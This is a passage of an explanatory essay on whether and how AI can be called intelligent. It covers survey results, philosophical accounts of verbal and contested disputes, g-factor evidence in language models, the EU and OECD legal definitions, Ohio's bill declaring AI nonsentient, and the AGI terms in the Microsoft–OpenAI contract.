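| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Only 29 per cent agreed that the models were intelligent, and about 40 per cent expected later systems of a similar kind to be. These opinions are now two years old and concern much weaker models than today's, so the pattern of disagreement matters more than the totals. Students and senior researchers chose much the same criteria, but 56 per cent of the students called the models intelligent, compared with about 23 per cent of the senior researchers. If the two groups disagreed only about the definition, they should have chosen different criteria. They may instead have disagreed about what the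 models could do, or understood "reasoning" differently, since the survey defined it only as logical inference.

Respondents also said which of several animals and machines they considered intelligent. Language models ranked below ants and above amoebas. An ant can do far fewer things than a chatbot, so many respondents were evidently not judging by the range of tasks alone. Most respondents (62 per cent) thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

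### Banning the word

Some of the disagreement may be about language. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

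Chalmers proposes a test for such cases, the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original one, which roughly means that settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original question. If the parties find no such sentence, their dispute was probably verbal. When they have offered rival definitions, they can replace the word with a separate label for each definition and see what they still disagree about.

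Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments (intelligence₁), while Wang defines it as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (intelligence₂). Both sides can accept that a giant table copying the moves of AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent, has a great deal of intelligence₁ and no intelligence₂, which leaves them no disagreement about the table itself. The DishBrain dispute was largely verbal in the same way, since whether the cells counted as sentient depended on whether "sentience" was used in Friston's sense or the ordinary one.

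Jaeger's view that algorithms can't be generally intelligent is only partly about what "intelligent" means. He also predicts that a system with no life to maintain will be unable to tell what is relevant in a badly defined problem, and his critics can test that. If he turned out to be wrong, he might still not call such a system intelligent, because his definition also requires a system to set its own goals.

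Searle's dispute with his critics is harder to classify. If both sides give up the words "intelligence", "understanding" and "meaning" in turn, they may be left asking whether a program has conscious experience, with no other way to put the question. Chalmers allows that some concepts are so basic that people can't express a real disagreement about them without using the word itself. Experience may well be one of these concepts, so failing to restate the question wouldn't show that there was no real disagreement.

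The strongest reply to the verbal explanation is that people sometimes need to settle what a word means. Chalmers accepts this for laws, contracts and promises, where somebody's rights may depend on what a term covers. Scientists also have to decide which concepts are worth using. Astronomers could agree on every fact about Pluto's size and orbit and still argue about which definition of "planet" is most useful. Chalmers counts that as an argument about language, but the astronomers may still find it worthwhile. In AI research, the choice of concept affects which tests people build and which projects they fund.

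### One ability or several

The definition may also stay contested because people are describing different abilities. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the opposing views realism and pluralism. Realists think intelligence is a single universal capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. Pluralists think it is many capacities, each suited to a particular environment, that cannot be ranked on a common scale. Most researchers never state a view, and many fall somewhere between the two, but their methods often show which way they lean. A realist combines a model's test results into one score and treats steady improvement across many tests as progress towards general intelligence. A pluralist reports the results separately and treats the improvement as progress on those tests only.

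The desert ant illustrates the disagreement. While searching for food, it tracks the distance and direction it has travelled, and it can then head straight home. This works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists answer that ants and people both solve the problem of finding an efficient path under uncertainty and differ only in their methods. Pluralists reply that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with pluralism. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, nearly every living thing has it and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

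One reason to expect intelligence to be several abilities, according to the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, is that the abilities trade off against one another. She distinguishes exploring, or finding out how the world works, from exploiting, or using what one already knows to get what one wants. In a 2014 experiment by Gopnik and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds were better than adults at learning that a machine needed a combination of blocks to turn on. Adults tended to stick to the more usual rule that one block is enough. Gopnik also includes caring, the ability to help another creature develop and reach its own goals.

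A choice between cafés shows why exploring and exploiting conflict. Suppose a familiar café is worth 7 points per visit, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. On the last day of a holiday, the familiar café is better, since the new one averages only 6. With ten visits left, someone who tries the new café and then keeps going to the better of the two earns 82.5 points on average, compared with 70 for never trying it. A young creature has many choices ahead of it, so it has more reason to explore.

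But realists can use the same calculation to reply that a single agent maximising its total points would know when to do each. The two conflict because time is limited, which doesn't prove that they are separate capacities. This reply applies less easily to caring. A designer could reward a machine for someone else's success, but the machine would first have to find out what that person was trying to do, and its help may change that person's aims.

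Psychologists have better evidence for a general capacity. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, they have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A single statistical factor, called g, typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in scores on a varied set of tests. This is hard to explain if human abilities are entirely separate.

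But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the correlation could arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, half of what each uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no single process is used in every test. Oldenburg and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or a useful summary.

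In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that language models' scores also correlate positively, across a dozen tests and nearly 600 models. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues had analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. The correlations are probably due in large part to differences in size and training. A larger model trained on more text usually improves at almost everything, just as schoolchildren's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the tests depend on the same ability.

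For this reason, we can't infer from a machine's test score what we would infer from the same score for a person. A person with a doctorate's worth of knowledge can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 scored well on knowledge and close to zero on storing new memories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways. An excellent IQ test result therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI has wider ability, and a mistake on an easy question doesn't prove that it lacks general ability.

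### A word for judging performances

Perhaps "intelligent" describes how well someone does something rather than naming an ability. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a clown who trips on purpose may move like a clumsy person, but the fall is clever because the clown has practised it and times it to suit the audience. Ryle denied that a separate, hidden act of thinking must come first. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of planning, that planning would need planning too, and nobody could start.

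Tim Crane also argues, in *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, that intelligence is not a concept a theory can usefully work with, and that in a sense no such psychological category exists. The abstracts in CFUL's *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2026* (2026), from the University of Lisbon's philosophy centre, develop this idea by arguing that people use "intelligent" mainly to evaluate how someone or something exercises a cognitive capacity, much as they might call the exercise careful or sloppy. On this view, it makes sense to judge a machine's performance as intelligent, but researchers who look for the nature of intelligence itself will find nothing and should instead ask which cognitive tasks computers can perform. The abstracts also note that Turing's 1950 paper hardly mentions intelligence, because he asked whether machines can think.

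*An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022) discusses Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept". He thought that whether people see intelligence in something depends on their own state of mind and training as well as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out the rules a machine follows will be less inclined to call it intelligent than someone who hasn't.

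This account explains why people can change their verdict on a machine that hasn't changed, and why more facts don't always end an argument. But an evaluative word can still refer to something whose nature we can discover. "Healthy" is a term of approval, and doctors have learned a great deal about what makes an animal healthy. Most performances that people admire as intelligent might similarly depend on one kind of process, such as building a compact model of the situation. Whether they do is a question for research and can't be settled by analyzing the word.

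Someone who treats intelligence as a standard also has to decide what the standard covers. Ryle thought that observers can't tell from one bull's-eye whether a soldier is a good shot, and need to see more shots in different conditions. Block's lookup table would have an excellent record in any hour-long conversation. An observer who denies that its replies are intelligent must judge how it produced them as well as how good they are, which Ryle's followers may not want to do.

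The blogger luccogzest, in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, draws a practical lesson from biology, which advanced through theories of metabolism, heredity and evolution rather than by settling what life "really is". This is good advice for researchers, but less useful to a court that has to apply a statute containing the word "intelligence".

### Disputes that may have no end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disputing certain concepts, such as art and democracy, and that this isn't a sign of confusion. He called these concepts essentially contested. Such a concept expresses approval and applies to something complex, whose parts people can reasonably rank differently, and its use can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute how it uses the concept, and defends its own use against theirs. All sides look back to an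 admired example, and Gallie thought their competition could help preserve or develop what was valuable in it.

Intelligence meets most of these conditions. People value it, and they give different weights to speed, learning, range and judgement. As machines have improved, people have revised what counts as intelligence. All sides start from the example of human intelligence, although "democracy" has a more definite history to look back to. The arguments have sometimes been productive. In responding to Block's table, for instance, people had to say whether a system's inner workings matter.

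Gallie's word "essentially" is hard to justify, because a dispute that can't end looks just like one that hasn't ended yet. Before the 1760s people often failed to distinguish heat from temperature. Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which gave scientists two exact concepts. Many researchers now similarly separate the range of a system's skills from how quickly it acquires new ones. Gallie can answer that people would still compete for the word "intelligent" because it brings prestige and money. That seems likely, and it makes his account more convincing about public argument than about research.

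### Charges of bad faith

If calling a system intelligent brings prestige, people may choose a definition because it gives the answer they want. Defenders of AI have long complained that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the writer and computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence would beat every human player. Deep Blue did not have general intelligence, and when it began winning games against the world champion in 1996, Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had supposed.

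That change of mind was reasonable. Hofstadter had treated brilliant chess as evidence of a broader ability, and a machine then played it without that ability, by examining some 200 million positions a second. It would have been dishonest to call chess sufficient for intelligence and then take that back only because a machine had won. Critics can avoid suspicion of this by saying beforehand what would change their minds and by applying any new requirement to people as well.

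*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, makes the opposite charge. It argues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence on unfamiliar tasks, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years. According to the essay, others later weakened it to high benchmark scores or doing a large share of paid work, while commercial incentives grew. The essay counts the argument by Chen and colleagues, that general intelligence has already arrived, as one of these weakened versions.

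The charge is plausible for definitions that require only benchmark scores, since developers can train for a known test. It is less fair to Chen and colleagues, who ask for both breadth and depth, and later results in mathematics have weakened it further. A model that solves hundreds of open problems is not repeating answers to a familiar test, although this doesn't establish that it is reliable outside mathematics. The meaning of AGI was probably never as settled as the essay suggests. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Bryson remembers it as a pejorative, implying that everyone else's work on narrower problems was less worthwhile.

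Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer project. Bender considers it a marketing term from the start and traces how people have used the idea to decide who receives resources. McCarthy later admitted that he chose the name partly to avoid association with Wiener's cybernetics. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a particular definition, but it doesn't settle whether any machine is intelligent, because a name invented to attract money can still turn out to describe something.

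Definitions of intelligence have done much worse harm to people. One of Højer and colleagues' respondents objected to the whole notion because of its origins in eugenics and racism, and chose criteria only because the survey required it. American officials in the early twentieth century used intelligence tests to label people "feeble-minded", and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise them. Even if the tests measured something, this history shows how easily people turn a score for certain abilities into a judgement of someone's worth, which is a strong reason not to make rights depend on a ranking of intelligence.

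### What regulators count as an AI system

Regulators need a definition that companies can use to determine whether a law applies to them, and they have mostly avoided defining intelligence. The OECD describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words. Neither definition mentions sentience, consciousness or understanding.

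The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", so a system can qualify even if its objective came from training and nobody wrote it down. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether a machine's goals are really its own, the question that divided Sutton from his critics.

Whether a system meets the European definition depends mostly on whether it infers how to produce its outputs. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This excludes an ordinary thermostat and, most likely, Block's table, however well it converses. A language-model agent is clearly covered, while a bacterium is excluded because it is not a machine. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that also exclude some programs based on traditional search, such as a chess program. Deep Blue,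 a landmark of artificial intelligence, could therefore fall outside the European legal definition of an AI system.

The guidelines also separate a system's objectives from its intended purpose. The objectives are internal and concern the task the system performs. The intended purpose is the use and setting the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department do its work. Fulfilling that purpose also depends on things outside the system, such as whether staff ask questions the documents cover.

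A provider's duties depend heavily on a system's intended purpose, because the Act classes uses such as screening job applicants as high-risk. This is extrinsic purpose, which Kant contrasted with the intrinsic purpose of organisms, and the law does not require the intrinsic kind. Distinguishing the two also helps to locate faults. If past managers were prejudiced, a hiring system may predict their choices very well and still be bad at its intended purpose of finding the best applicants.

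### Declaring machines non-sentient

Some American legislators want the law to take a position on sentience. In September 2025 Thad Claggett, a Republican who chairs the technology committee of the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under Ohio law (Meeker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). It would also deny them legal personhood and stop them from marrying, owning property, running a company or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

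The bill's definition of AI covers any system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the definition applies whether or not people call the system artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The declaration would therefore still cover a machine however capable it became.

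The committee held hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in April 2026. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends.

Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* (2025) describes the Ohio bill as the latest of several state measures on AI personhood that year. Idaho had already denied personhood to AI, animals and natural features in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting AI personhood in 2024. None of these three laws addresses whether machines can feel.

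Claggett's main concern is responsibility. He told News From The States that courts must be able to hold that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". This aim is sensible, but it doesn't require a declaration about sentience. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it and dogs don't. A legislature could make owners and developers liable for what their systems do without deciding whether those systems have experiences.

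The declaration would matter more if evidence of machine suffering appeared, because a rule that covers "all purposes" could stop an Ohio court from considering that evidence until the legislature changed the law. A legislature can decide how the law treats a system, but it can't make a scientific claim true. Supporters might reply, correctly, that courts are poorly placed to judge theories of consciousness, but a law that postponed the question or referred it to experts would also deal with that problem.

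### Artificial general intelligence in a contract

For several years, the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) affected Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI from 2019 onwards and received a licence to its technology, but the licence excluded AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI, so its interpretation of the definition could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models.

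In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Højer and colleagues mention this report and expect most of their respondents to be sceptical of a definition that leaves out generalisation and reasoning.

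By Carnap's standards, the profit test is exact and simple but has little similarity to the old concept. A company could pass it by earning $100 billion from an unintelligent product, and a highly intelligent machine would fail it if its makers gave the machine away. The test's clear merit as a contract term is that accountants can apply it without a theory of mind. But calling it a test for AGI is misleading, because readers will assume that a claim to have reached AGI is about what the machine can do.

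OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. This took the decision away from OpenAI, which had a direct interest in it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. But the public announcement included no definition of AGI for the panel to apply, and experts who disagree about which systems are intelligent would probably also have disagreed about whether a system was AGI.

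In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of the progress of its technology. Neither company has to prove that a machine is or isn't generally intelligent to determine what is owed.
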